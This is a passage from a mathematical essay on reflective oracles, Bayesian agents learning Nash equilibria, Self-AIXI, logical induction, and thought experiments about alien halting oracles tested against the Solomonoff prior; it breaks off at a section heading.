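2. Define the acceptable corrections of this guess. A query's corrected probability is 1 if the guess for its machine is above p and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, any value is acceptable.
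3. A machine's corrected probability is the average of the guesses for the states it could be in one step later. If that step consults the oracle, the guessed probability of "yes" gives the weights.
4. For every guess, the acceptable corrections form a convex set, so the average of two acceptable corrections is also acceptable. The guesses and corrections also meet the theorem's other conditions, such as continuity in a suitable sense.
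5. By a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many dimensions, some guess is an acceptable correction of itself. That guess defines a reflective oracle.

For L alone, the guess is a single number r. The correction is 1 if r is below 1/2 and 0 if r is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the correction can be any number from 0 to 1, and only there can r equal its own correction. Without randomisation at 1/2, no fixed point would exist.

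This proof doesn't show how to find an oracle. Leike and colleagues gave a search that finds one in the limit. At level k, the search assigns approximate probabilities, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, to the first k queries, and runs the machines in those queries for k steps to check for violations. If it finds none, it extends the table to the next level, and it backtracks if no extension works. Each level has finitely many options, and because a reflective oracle exists, some path runs through all the levels. The search therefore backtracks to each level only finitely often, and its tables converge to a reflective oracle, which is limit-computable.

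A reflective oracle therefore need not let a machine determine which programs halt. If a machine could solve the halting problem using this limit-computable oracle, it could compute the oracle's answers about itself without querying the oracle. It could then deterministically do the opposite of what they predict, so the oracle could not answer consistently.

Limit-computability also means that an ordinary program can approach the oracle, and the agents that use it, in the limit.

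### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used as hypotheses all environments that a machine with a given reflective oracle can produce. When a machine might run forever, the oracle fills in the missing probability. The Bayesian mixture of these environments is itself in this class, and so are its predictions, whereas the predictions of Levin's mixture fall outside Levin's class.

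The best responses also belong to the class. To choose between moves a and b with expected values V(a) and V(b), on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent describes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(a)-V(b)+1\big).$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and plays a if the answer is "yes" and b if it is "no". If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and the agent plays a. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, which is harmless because both moves are equally good. Such ties keep AIXI's exact choices from being limit-computable. The reflective version of AIXI lets the oracle break them, so its strategy is limit-computable even though its hypotheses include other agents like itself.

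In matching pennies, let s be the probability that player 2 plays heads, and t the probability that player 1 does. For player 1, heads wins with probability s and tails with probability 1 − s, so E outputs 1 with probability s. Player 1 in effect asks the oracle whether s is greater than 1/2, and plays heads if it is. Player 2 asks whether 1 − t is greater than 1/2. If s were above 1/2, player 1 would always play heads, so player 2 would always play tails and s would be 0, a contradiction. The other cases where s or t differs from 1/2 fail in the same way, so the oracle has to randomise its answers, and each player plays heads with probability 1/2.

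Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in games with any number of players and moves, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. The players in their theorem know one another's programs. Wyeth and colleagues proved the corresponding result for players who have to learn, which Leike and colleagues had suggested but not fully proved. They built a single strategy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it, in the sense in which the Solomonoff prior dominates every computable measure. If each player in a computable, infinitely repeated game expects the others to play according to ζ, and uses the shared oracle to compute and play a best response, then with probability 1 play eventually comes within any chosen margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

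The class escapes Nachbar's theorem because it violates purity. If $T_1, T_2, \dots$ is a list of all the machines, one strategy is to query the oracle in round t for the move $T_t$ is more likely to make, then make the other one. This strategy is certain to differ from every deterministic strategy in the class in at least one round. It can still belong to the class because it tosses a coin in the round where it reaches itself on the list.

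The escape from Foster and Young's result depends on computability. The theorem covers only computable games, so it excludes almost all games whose payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, because such payoffs are uncomputable with probability 1. If the change in payoffs is computable, the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the players' beliefs give both moves exactly equal value. This may be mathematically satisfactory, but it's hard to imagine real players whose beliefs meet such an exact condition.

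### Games whose rules the players don't know

The learning result so far assumes that the players know the game. If they don't, the kind of prior that keeps AIXI on a bad policy can do the same to Bayesian players, even when the prior contains a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever. Player 2 keeps playing heads and wins one round in three, although repeating tails, tails, heads would win every round.

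Players who use Thompson sampling do better. Wyeth and colleagues prove a theorem about extensive-form games, which can have any number of moves, including moves that some players can't see. The players need not know the rules, or even that other players exist. If every player's strategy is computable with the shared oracle and asymptotically optimal for the class, the probability that each strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. Thompson sampling meets these conditions if the prior's weights sum to 1 and can be computed to any accuracy with the oracle. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so some limit-computable strategies converge to approximate equilibrium in every computable game of this kind. Leike proved an earlier version in his thesis.

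This equilibrium is weaker than the one players reach when they know one another's strategies, because learners may still respond badly in situations that never come up. Traps can also make the guarantee empty, as they can for a single agent.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that predicts its own behaviour faces the same problem, with its future self as the other player. AIXI searches through all its possible future plans. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead learns to predict its own future actions and picks the action with the best expected result, assuming it then acts as predicted. At first it plans only one step ahead. As it learns that its future self will also choose well by planning, its choices take more and more steps into account.

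Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under certain conditions. One condition is that the strategies Self-AIXI considers include its own. They did not show that any class of strategies meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues proved that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle does, and Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result. Another condition limits how much worse the agent's predicted behaviour may become after an unusual action. No one has shown that any class meets this second condition, and Meulemans and colleagues found that it fails for Solomonoff-type mixtures.

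Self-AIXI still has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study instead predict their actions and observations together, like joint AIXI, so they treat their own actions as evidence, including about others who may reason as they do. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent thinks that with probability c the other player is a copy and will make the same move, and that otherwise the other player will defect. It expects 3c from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if c is greater than 1/3. Critics object that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so the agent should defect.

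Meulemans and colleagues proved that if such agents have a grain of truth and give every finite history positive probability, their beliefs about what will happen become accurate, while each keeps playing a best response to its own beliefs. They call this a subjective embedded equilibrium. But they also proved that in general games, any set of deterministic strategies is such an equilibrium for some beliefs, because the agents never test their beliefs about actions they don't take.

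To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extended the reflective-oracle construction and also devised an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle τ answers questions about only one thing, the predictions of the mixture

$$\rho(h)=\sum_M w_M\,\lambda_M^{\tau}(h).$$

Here M ranges over machines that can consult the oracle τ, $w_M$ is the prior weight of M, and $\lambda_M^\tau(h)$ is the probability that M's output begins with h. A query to the oracle asks whether ρ gives the next bit b a probability greater than p after history h. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less, and may randomise if it equals p. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior with positive weights. They also proved that, with probability 1, ρ's predictions converge to the true probabilities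 in any universe that one of these machines produces.

Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle does not reassign the missing probability of machines that run forever, so ρ is closer to Solomonoff's original mixture. However, all the agents must share one prior, and a machine must fix a limit on its queries before each bit of output. Agents that use this oracle can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

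### Sharing an oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and the theorems require all the players to use the same one. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and they pass safely if both choose their own left or both choose their own right. The three equilibria are both choosing left, both choosing right, and both tossing a coin. By Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem, each equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. If one driver's oracle produces "both left" and the other's produces "both right", they crash, although each has chosen a best response to what its oracle predicts. By requiring a shared oracle, the theory assumes the agreement it was supposed to explain.

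If the drivers met every day, each could learn any computable habit of the other, because the class contains every computable law, whichever oracle defines the class. But an agent with a different oracle may have habits that are not computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability law is computable with some reflective oracle. For a machine that never produces an output, q can take any value, and an infinite series of such choices can encode anything, including the digits of Chaitin's Omega. They call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

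The theorems still need realizability. The true world must be computable with the agent's oracle, though it no longer has to be computable without it. If that oracle is the limit-computable one, an opponent who plays the digits of the halting sequence is still not among the agent's hypotheses.

### Agents that are merely large

Agents that run on ordinary computers are programs, perhaps with a source of random bits. If they play a computable game, their world is computable, so the proof that each player's world is uncomputable does not apply to them. But each may still be too limited to model the other. An agent that mixes all programs up to a certain length and running time is too slow to be one of those programs, and in general it is also too slow to be in the mixture of a rival with the same design. Each is again wrong about the other, even though a larger reasoner could predict them both.

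A larger agent can have a grain of truth about a smaller one. If the smaller agent is deterministic and the larger one gives it a prior weight of $2^{-b}$, the larger agent loses at most b rounds of matching pennies and wins the rest. It loses a round only if it gave the actual move a probability of at most 1/2. Each such round adds at least one bit to its log loss, which cannot exceed b bits in total. The smaller agent could protect itself by tossing a coin, which wins half the rounds on average against an opponent of any size. But a Bayesian that expects a computable pattern tosses a coin only when its forecast is exactly 1/2.

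The limit-computable oracle gives agents of equal size no usable method, because they cannot tell when an approximation is good enough. Wyeth and colleagues observe that real agents have to cut off the regress of "I think that you think" somewhere, and that a reflective oracle is one model of how they do so. Two copies of the same AI system would cut it off in the same way, which comes close to sharing an oracle. Systems trained separately by different developers have no such reason to agree, so they would have to learn each other's habits from experience, and none of these theorems guarantees that they would succeed.

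## Proofs about logical beliefs: what logical induction takes to be computable

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited time, and some agents can consult a reflective oracle. Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with neither should assign probabilities to facts that it could work out but has not.

### Not knowing what follows

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We can't work out the output by reasoning if it depends on a coin toss we didn't see, but we can, given enough time, if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

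Probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", since any statement implies every mathematical truth. Anyone who follows this law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and must already know every other consequence of the axioms. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

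A program can easily be right about theorems eventually by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 when it finds a proof. The difficulty is assigning sensible probabilities before it has a proof, such as 10% that a distant digit of π is a 7.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market with four parts.

1. A deductive process publishes a finite set $D_n$ of proven sentences on day n, and never withdraws any. For example, $D_n$ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
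2. The market gives each sentence φ a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 on day n. A share of φ is worth \$1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
3. A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far, including today's. The number of shares must change continuously with the prices. The trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
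4. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, which may be unknown. The theory therefore values them in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that agrees with $D_n$ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Such a trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

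If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can profit by buying one share every day. Once the deductive process outputs the sentence, each share is worth \$1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. The most it could ever have lost is what it spent before the proof.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost \$5. Once "φ or ψ" is published, at least one of the two is true in each plausible world, so the shares are worth at least \$10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only for proofs would price provability instead of truth. Valuing shares in plausible worlds lets an unprovable sentence keep a positive price, and makes the prices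 of φ and "not φ" add up to 1 in the limit.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains intuitively why such a market reasons well. If an efficient method could detect a pattern not yet reflected in the prices, a trader could use it to profit, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern. For instance, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. The price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" tends to one dollar, even if running the program on input n takes $2^n$ days. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

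*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction with estimating a mathematical quantity from arguments about it. A logical inductor gives weight to methods based on how well they have worked so far, not on any argument that they should work.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

Trades depend on prices, and prices depend on trades because they have to leave the traders no profit. If a sentence χ states "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", a trader that could buy χ whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise would win at any price. The continuity condition rules out this strategy, because a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

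The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one and then finds prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing:

1. List all pairs of a program and a time limit of the permitted kind. If a program does not produce a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. For each trader k and each whole number b, make a version that scales down its trades so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.
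3. Add these versions together with weights $2^{-k-b}$, including only the first n traders on day n. All the versions together can lose at most \$2, so if any one of them makes unlimited gains, the combined trader does too.
4. Adjust the prices. If the combined trader would buy $T(V)[\varphi]$ shares of φ at prices V, with sales counted as negative, the adjusted price is
$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\varphi)=\max\big(0,\ \min\big(1,\ V(\varphi)+T(V)[\varphi]\big)\big).$$
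By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices is left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that cost \$1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world.
5. Search through fractions for prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

For example, if the combined trader buys 2(0.7 − p) shares at price p, a price of 0.6 moves to 0.8, and only a price of 0.7 stays the same.

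The combined trader gains less than \$1 in total over all days, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the market. Unlike a reflective oracle, the market is computable, because each day's search involves finitely many sentences and allows a small error.

### What has to be computable

A program must be able to list the traders and run each of them within a known time, and it must have the finite set $D_n$ on day $n$. The prices are then computable.

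Logical induction does not require the truth of sentences to be computable, because the algorithm uses only what the deductive process has output so far. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, and no program can even list all the truths of arithmetic without including falsehoods.

The sentences can also be about observations. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using the bits of a webcam image, which the deductive process would publish as they arrive. They define a deductive process as computable, and the bits from a webcam in an uncomputable world might not be. But the algorithm needs only the sentences published up to day n, and the proof that the combined trader cannot profit holds for any sequence of published sentences. A program that receives the bits as input therefore meets the criterion even if no program could have produced them. Like the regret guarantee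 for the Solomonoff prior, the criterion restricts the competitors without requiring the world to be computable.

### Beliefs in the limit

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices, written $P_\infty$, obey the laws of probability, with probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms disprove. For a consistent set of axioms Γ, Garrabrant and colleagues prove the following:

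- If Γ does not disprove φ, then $P_\infty(\varphi)>0$, and if Γ does not prove φ, then $P_\infty(\varphi)<1$. They call this non-dogmatism.
- If a program can list the sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ and they are all consistent together with Γ, there is some ε > 0 such that $P_\infty(\varphi_n)\ge\varepsilon$ for every n. This is uniform non-dogmatism.
- Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. For some constant C > 0, $P_\infty(\varphi)\ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$ if Γ does not disprove φ, and $P_\infty(\varphi)\le 1-C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$ if Γ does not prove it. These are the Occam bounds.
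- Add symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ that Γ does not mention, and let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that these bits begin with the string x. For some C > 0, $P_\infty(x)\ge C\,M(x)$ for every x, where M is the Solomonoff prior. No constant makes the reverse inequality true for every x, so the domination is strict.

The proof of non-dogmatism uses a trader with \$1. The trader buys one share of φ when the price falls to 50 cents, another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most \$1. As long as Γ doesn't disprove φ, some plausible world makes every share worth \$1, so the trader would exploit the market.

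These theorems partly fulfil Dai's hope that a theory of uncertainty about mathematics would handle descriptions such as "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". If set theory is consistent, a logical inductor that uses its axioms gives the continuum hypothesis a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, and so counts the description partly towards 0 and partly towards 1.

### Bits that report which programs halt

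The hypothesis that an observed sequence of bits reports which programs halt can be expressed by a list of sentences, "$b_n$ is 1 exactly if program n halts", one for each n. A program can print this list, and the sentences are consistent with Peano arithmetic because it does not mention the bits. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is then some ε > 0 such that, for every n, the limiting beliefs give probability above ε to the first n sentences all being true. The limiting beliefs therefore give the whole hypothesis positive probability.

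The Solomonoff prior gives probabilities only to sequences, so to compare it with this, let S be the set of all sequences that would be correct reports in some world consistent with the axioms. S contains the true halting sequence and others, because a program that actually never halts does halt in some consistent worlds if the axioms cannot prove that it never halts. Every sequence in S is right about the programs that halt and the programs that the axioms prove will never halt.

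$P_\infty$ gives S a probability of at least ε, and M gives it zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove strict domination with a similar set, the sequences that separate programs that output 0 from programs that output 1. Their argument can be adapted to S:

1. Suppose M gave S a probability r > 0. For some length k, the strings of length k that begin sequences in S would have a total probability between r and 1.2r.
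2. For any program n, let n′ be the program that runs n, halts if n outputs 1, and otherwise runs forever. Approximate M from below on longer and longer continuations of those strings, until the total reaches 0.8r. Then take a majority vote, weighted by probability, on the bit for n′.
3. If n outputs 1, this bit is 1 in every sequence in S, and if n outputs 0, it is 0 in all of them. If the vote were wrong, at least 0.4r of the probability would lie outside S. That would leave at most 0.8r for S, which has r. So the vote is always right.
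4. This gives a program that always answers and tells programs that output 1 from programs that output 0. But we could then write a program that applies this test to its own code and outputs the opposite of the answer, so M cannot give S a positive probability.

The argument fails for $P_\infty$ at step 2. Approximations to M only rise, so once the total reaches 0.8r it never drops below that, but the prices that converge to $P_\infty$ can fall again. $P_\infty$ is limit-computable, though no program can approximate it from below.

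The theorem shows that $P_\infty$ assigns positive probability to S as a whole, but not that it assigns positive probability to the true halting sequence alone. M assigns the true sequence probability zero but still predicts it very well, so the advantage of $P_\infty$ on this sequence may be small.

$P_\infty$ can give a law positive probability without ever learning what the law implies. Let D be the diagonal sequence for $P_\infty$, on which it loses at least 1 bit on every digit. Arithmetic can define D, so the law "the bits are the digits of D" gets positive probability for the same reason the halting law does. Both facts can hold because the digits of D differ between worlds consistent with the axioms.

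### Why the regret guarantee still holds

The Solomonoff prior's list contains only hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, and the prior never falls more than a fixed number of bits behind any of them. Because $P_\infty$ is not on the list, this bound does not apply to it, and on some strings the prior's probability is smaller than that of $P_\infty$ by an arbitrarily large factor.

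Anyone who uses a logical inductor to predict has to stop it on some day. Suppose a forecaster runs the market for $n^2$ days before predicting the nth bit, then reads off the prices and adjusts them to add up to 1. This forecaster is computable, so it is on M's list, and M predicts at least as well in the long run. The same is true for any other computable stopping rule, and only the inductor's limiting beliefs outdo M.

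### What the criterion leaves open

The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true if we set them to 0 on each of the first million days.

There is also no computable bound on how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of \$1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that is outside some margin after the day computed for it. One of these searches would always succeed, since the price of a sentence without a proof tends to a limit below \$1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems. Mercier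 and colleagues' objection to limit-computable priors therefore applies to $P_\infty$, although the inductor's daily prices do at least come to reflect efficiently computable patterns long before the proofs are found.

Even in the limit, logical induction lacks some forms of learning from examples. Mercier and colleagues discuss a condition named after the logician Haim Gaifman, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number up to n has it. This condition fails for a program that never halts when the axioms cannot prove that it never halts. For every n, the axioms disprove "it halts within n steps", so this sentence has limiting probability 0, but "it halts" keeps a positive probability by non-dogmatism. That probability belongs to worlds with extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, in which the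 program halts after such a number of steps. Mercier and colleagues show that the condition would follow if every world contained only the ordinary numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable process can have coherent limiting beliefs and also become certain of every general law whose instances are all true.

The restriction to efficient traders is also essential. For each day n, let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time to run the whole market algorithm could calculate this price in advance. It would buy a share if the price was below 50 cents, since $\chi_n$ would then be true, and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents on each trade, and if it waited until $\chi_n$ was proved or disproved before trading again, it would never risk more than \$1. Its order is a fixed number of shares, so it meets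 the continuity condition. Every computable market can be exploited by some slower computable trader of this kind, just as every computable predictor fails on its own diagonal sequence.

Finally, a logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not make decisions. It has no way to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a choice. An agent comparing its options also needs to know what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. If the agent is a deterministic program, "the program takes this action" is a false mathematical statement. If the axioms disprove it, its probability converges to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that probabilities conditional on such a statement are reasonable.

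*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If FairBot runs out of time before finding a proof, it treats an opponent that almost certainly cooperates the same as one that almost certainly defects. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" while the search continues, but the agent would still need a rule for acting on that probability.

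## Thought experiments about a halting oracle in the world

The Solomonoff prior M gives probability zero to an endless sequence of correct reports about which programs halt, while a logical inductor can give positive probability to the hypothesis that its observations are such reports. To judge whether M's assignment of zero is a defect, logicians and AI theorists have asked what a sensible reasoner would do if such reports, usually sent by aliens, began to arrive.

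### The aliens' box

In a story from *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), aliens tell us that some of our universe's physical laws are uncomputable. They sell sealed boxes that answer one halting question per hour, and they give Earth a free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, and many people want to buy a box. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its designers gave it Solomonoff's prior, so it is certain that halting oracles do not exist and concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

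Dai concluded from this that the prior does not fully capture our intuitive notion of induction, because people would eventually accept the evidence. A prior based on oracle machines would have the same problem with a more powerful oracle. His own set-theoretic prior allows for the box, but it gives probability zero to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory. He thought such a device was very unlikely, but not impossible.

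A thought experiment like this can reveal a conflict between a formal rule and a judgement people would make on reflection. It can't settle which is wrong, and it isn't evidence that such boxes exist. Dai left open whether induction can't be formalised, nobody has found the right formalism yet, or our intuition is flawed. The argument also depends on correctly describing what the formal rule implies, and M's actual forecasts about the box differ from the AI's verdict in the story.

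### What the prior predicts about the box

Suppose the scientists ask about all programs in order of length. The first $2^k$ questions then cover the programs of up to about k bits. We can estimate M's total log loss on the correct answers from both sides:

1. These answers are the beginning of the halting sequence, so a short program can print them if it contains k and the number of the $2^k$ programs that halt. The number takes k bits and k itself about $2\log_2 k$, so M's loss is at most about $k+2\log_2 k$ bits, plus a constant.
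2. The answers determine roughly the first k digits of Chaitin's Omega. M can beat fair-coin odds on Omega by at most a fixed number of bits, so its loss is at least k bits, minus a constant.

Doubling the number of answers therefore adds about one bit to the loss on average. After 1,000 correct answers, M typically assigns a probability of about one half to the next 1,000 all being correct, and a probability below one in a thousand to an error on the next answer.

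An AI that forecasts with M would therefore attribute the correct answers to information in the box rather than to luck. Its leading hypotheses would be that the box contains a large but finite amount of information about halting. It would be certain that the box will eventually fail, but would never expect it to fail soon. If the sample had worked for a year, the AI would give roughly even odds to another faultless year, and whether it should allow the sale would depend on the price.

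The AI could make these forecasts only because M is uncomputable. A program's running time does not affect its weight in M, and the program in step 1 may run longer than any computable function of k. An AI we could build would have to learn from the times someone managed to check the box.

### Two devices with the same digits

Imagine two devices that display the digits of Omega, the second always showing each digit just after the first. A simple forecaster can give each digit on the first device probability 1/2 and be certain that the second will copy it. This forecaster loses one bit per pair of digits. If its program takes c bits, M's total loss over n pairs satisfies

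$$n-c'\ \le\ -\log_2 M(a_1a_1a_2a_2\dots a_na_n)\ \le\ n+c,$$

where $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are Omega's digits and c′ is another constant. The lower bound again comes from Omega's randomness. With c = 20, M loses at most about 1,020 bits on 1,000 pairs, whereas a forecaster that treated the devices as unrelated would lose 2,000. The normalised version of M also becomes nearly certain of each copied digit, by Lattimore and colleagues' theorem about patterns in otherwise arbitrary sequences.

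M thus learns how two uncomputable things are related without a hypothesis that produces either. The aliens' box corresponds to the first device, and the results of later checks correspond to the second. A forecaster can treat the box's answers as coin tosses and still predict that every check will agree with them. This rule is a short program, so even a computable approximation of M could come to rely on the box.

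### A printed sheet of Omega's digits

Now suppose the aliens sell a sheet of paper with 1,000 binary digits, which they say are the first digits of Omega. Mathematicians verify a few immediately and more over the following generations, at an ever slower pace. A buyer who at first gives the claim one chance in a million, and otherwise expects random digits, will give it odds of about 1,000 to 1 after 30 verified digits, because each match doubles the odds. The buyer will then trust the 970 unchecked digits too.

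M can learn to predict the verification results even though Omega is random by every effective test. It gives a 50% forecast for a digit that is not in its input, but the sheet is in its input, and the next verification result is a copy of a digit on the sheet. If the rule "verified digits match the sheet" takes 20 bits, its weight starts at about one in a million, and after 30 matches M's probability that the next digit will match is about the same as the buyer's.

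They still differ over the digits that nobody will ever verify. The buyer has an opinion about whether the 700th digit on the sheet is right, and this opinion may be true. M assigns probabilities only to observations, so if no observation will ever depend on that digit, M has no corresponding belief. Someone who wants a reasoner to have true beliefs about mathematics can reasonably count this against M. (A logical inductor does assign a probability to the sentence about the 700th digit.)

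But the buyer's trust is not automatically justified, because the aliens might know only the first 40 digits and have made up the rest. Until someone verifies the 41st digit, every check is as consistent with this fraud as with the aliens' claim, so the buyer's confidence in the later digits depends on how plausible the fraud seemed at the start.

### Wrong guesses and small losses

Yudkowsky replied in 2009 that the prior competes with computable reasoners and does not assume a computable world. His reply fits these cases because they involve forecasts that log loss can score. In the same exchange, Dai looked for games in which a good log loss does not help. In one, an adversary with a hypercomputer shows M its own diagonal sequence, in which each digit is the one to which M assigns the lower probability.

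M guesses wrong in every round of this game. No computable forecaster can beat fair-coin odds on the sequence by more than a constant, so half of its digits are 0s in the long run, and a player who always guesses 0 would be right about half the time.

Yudkowsky's answer was that M would be wrong by ever smaller margins, and the regret guarantee limits their total. Let M (in its normalised version) give probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon_t$ to its favoured digit in round t, so that the digit that appears gets $\tfrac12-\varepsilon_t$. If M can fall at most c bits behind the fair coin, then

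$$\prod_t(1-2\varepsilon_t)\ \ge\ 2^{-c},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_t\varepsilon_t\ \le\ \frac{c\ln2}{2}.$$

For c = 10, the margins $\varepsilon_t$ add up to less than 3.5 over the whole infinite sequence. How much this costs depends on the rules for betting:

| Rule for betting on M's favoured digit at even odds | Result |
|---|---|
| Stake \$1 in every round | Lose \$1 per round forever |
| Stake the fraction $2\varepsilon_t$ of current wealth | Keep at least 1/1,024 of the starting wealth |
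| Stake \$1 only if the expected gain exceeds a 2-cent fee | Make at most 346 bets |

The fraction in the second row maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so for this bettor, log loss measures money directly. M does badly when it has to make large bets on tiny differences in probability.

Dai also pointed to Hutter's bounds on the number of wrong guesses, but those bounds compare M with a forecaster who knows the true law, and they assume that law is computable. In an uncomputable world, M can therefore make infinitely more wrong guesses than a trivial program.

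### Bets with uncomputable stakes

Dai's other examples use the busy beaver function. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting when started on a blank tape, counting only machines that halt. It grows faster than any computable function. Suppose a person believes that the next digit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payment is BB(101)/BB(100), which is more than 1 because a machine with an extra state can run longer. So the person can accept the bet at a price of 1 without being able to calculate either number.

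Dai argued that such beliefs should count, and that M is no longer guaranteed to match a person who has them. Demski suggested treating them as incompletely specified probabilities, about which the person can prove only some facts. M can still match this one belief, because BB(100) is a particular whole number. A program that contains the table of the longest-running machine, which takes under 2,000 bits, can run that machine and count its steps. But no program can produce an endless list of forecasts that uses BB(1), BB(2), BB(3) and so on.

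Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case than the adversary, so Dai proposed a sequence made of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on, with the argument of BB doubling each time. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the digit is 0, and a bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$. After the first few rounds, a person who knows the rule does best by always betting on 1, because the expected total from those small payments before the next zero is far more than the 1 paid for betting on that zero correctly.

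An agent that uses M bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. It therefore bets on 0 in some rounds that have short descriptions, such as the one that would make the current run twice as long as the last. The real zeros come in rounds that take far more than 100 bits to describe, even given the earlier runs, so the agent doesn't bet on 0 in those rounds. Dai concluded that the agent wastes some bets in every run and falls behind the person without limit.

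The person follows a computable strategy justified by an uncomputable belief. The regret guarantee does not force M to imitate this strategy, because a forecaster that always gave 0 a probability below $2^{-100}$ would lose over 100 bits each time a 0 actually occurred. For log loss, the guarantee covers even rivals who start with the right answer, so it does not help to object that the person has an unfair advantage in knowing the rule.

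In the natural case, the agent's loss is a vanishing share of the winnings because the runs become so long. Dai therefore offered a slower sequence, in which the length of each run is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier runs. No run is then much longer than $2^{101}$. If we ignore constants, the agent bets on 0 in every round until the zero comes, and then bets on 1. This loss is not negligible, but the sequence again looks designed to defeat the agent, because it follows the agent's own betting threshold, much as the adversary follows M's forecasts.

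Dai also asked about people who add a hypercomputer to their own minds and think uncomputable thoughts. Such a person could predict Omega's digits perfectly, while M would lose one bit per digit. But if M receives the hypercomputer's output before predicting, it can copy the digits too. Anything the person calculates from that output can also be calculated by a program on M's list that takes the output as input. The person's advantage comes from private access to the device, or from choosing which questions to ask it.

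### Whether a finite test could reveal an oracle

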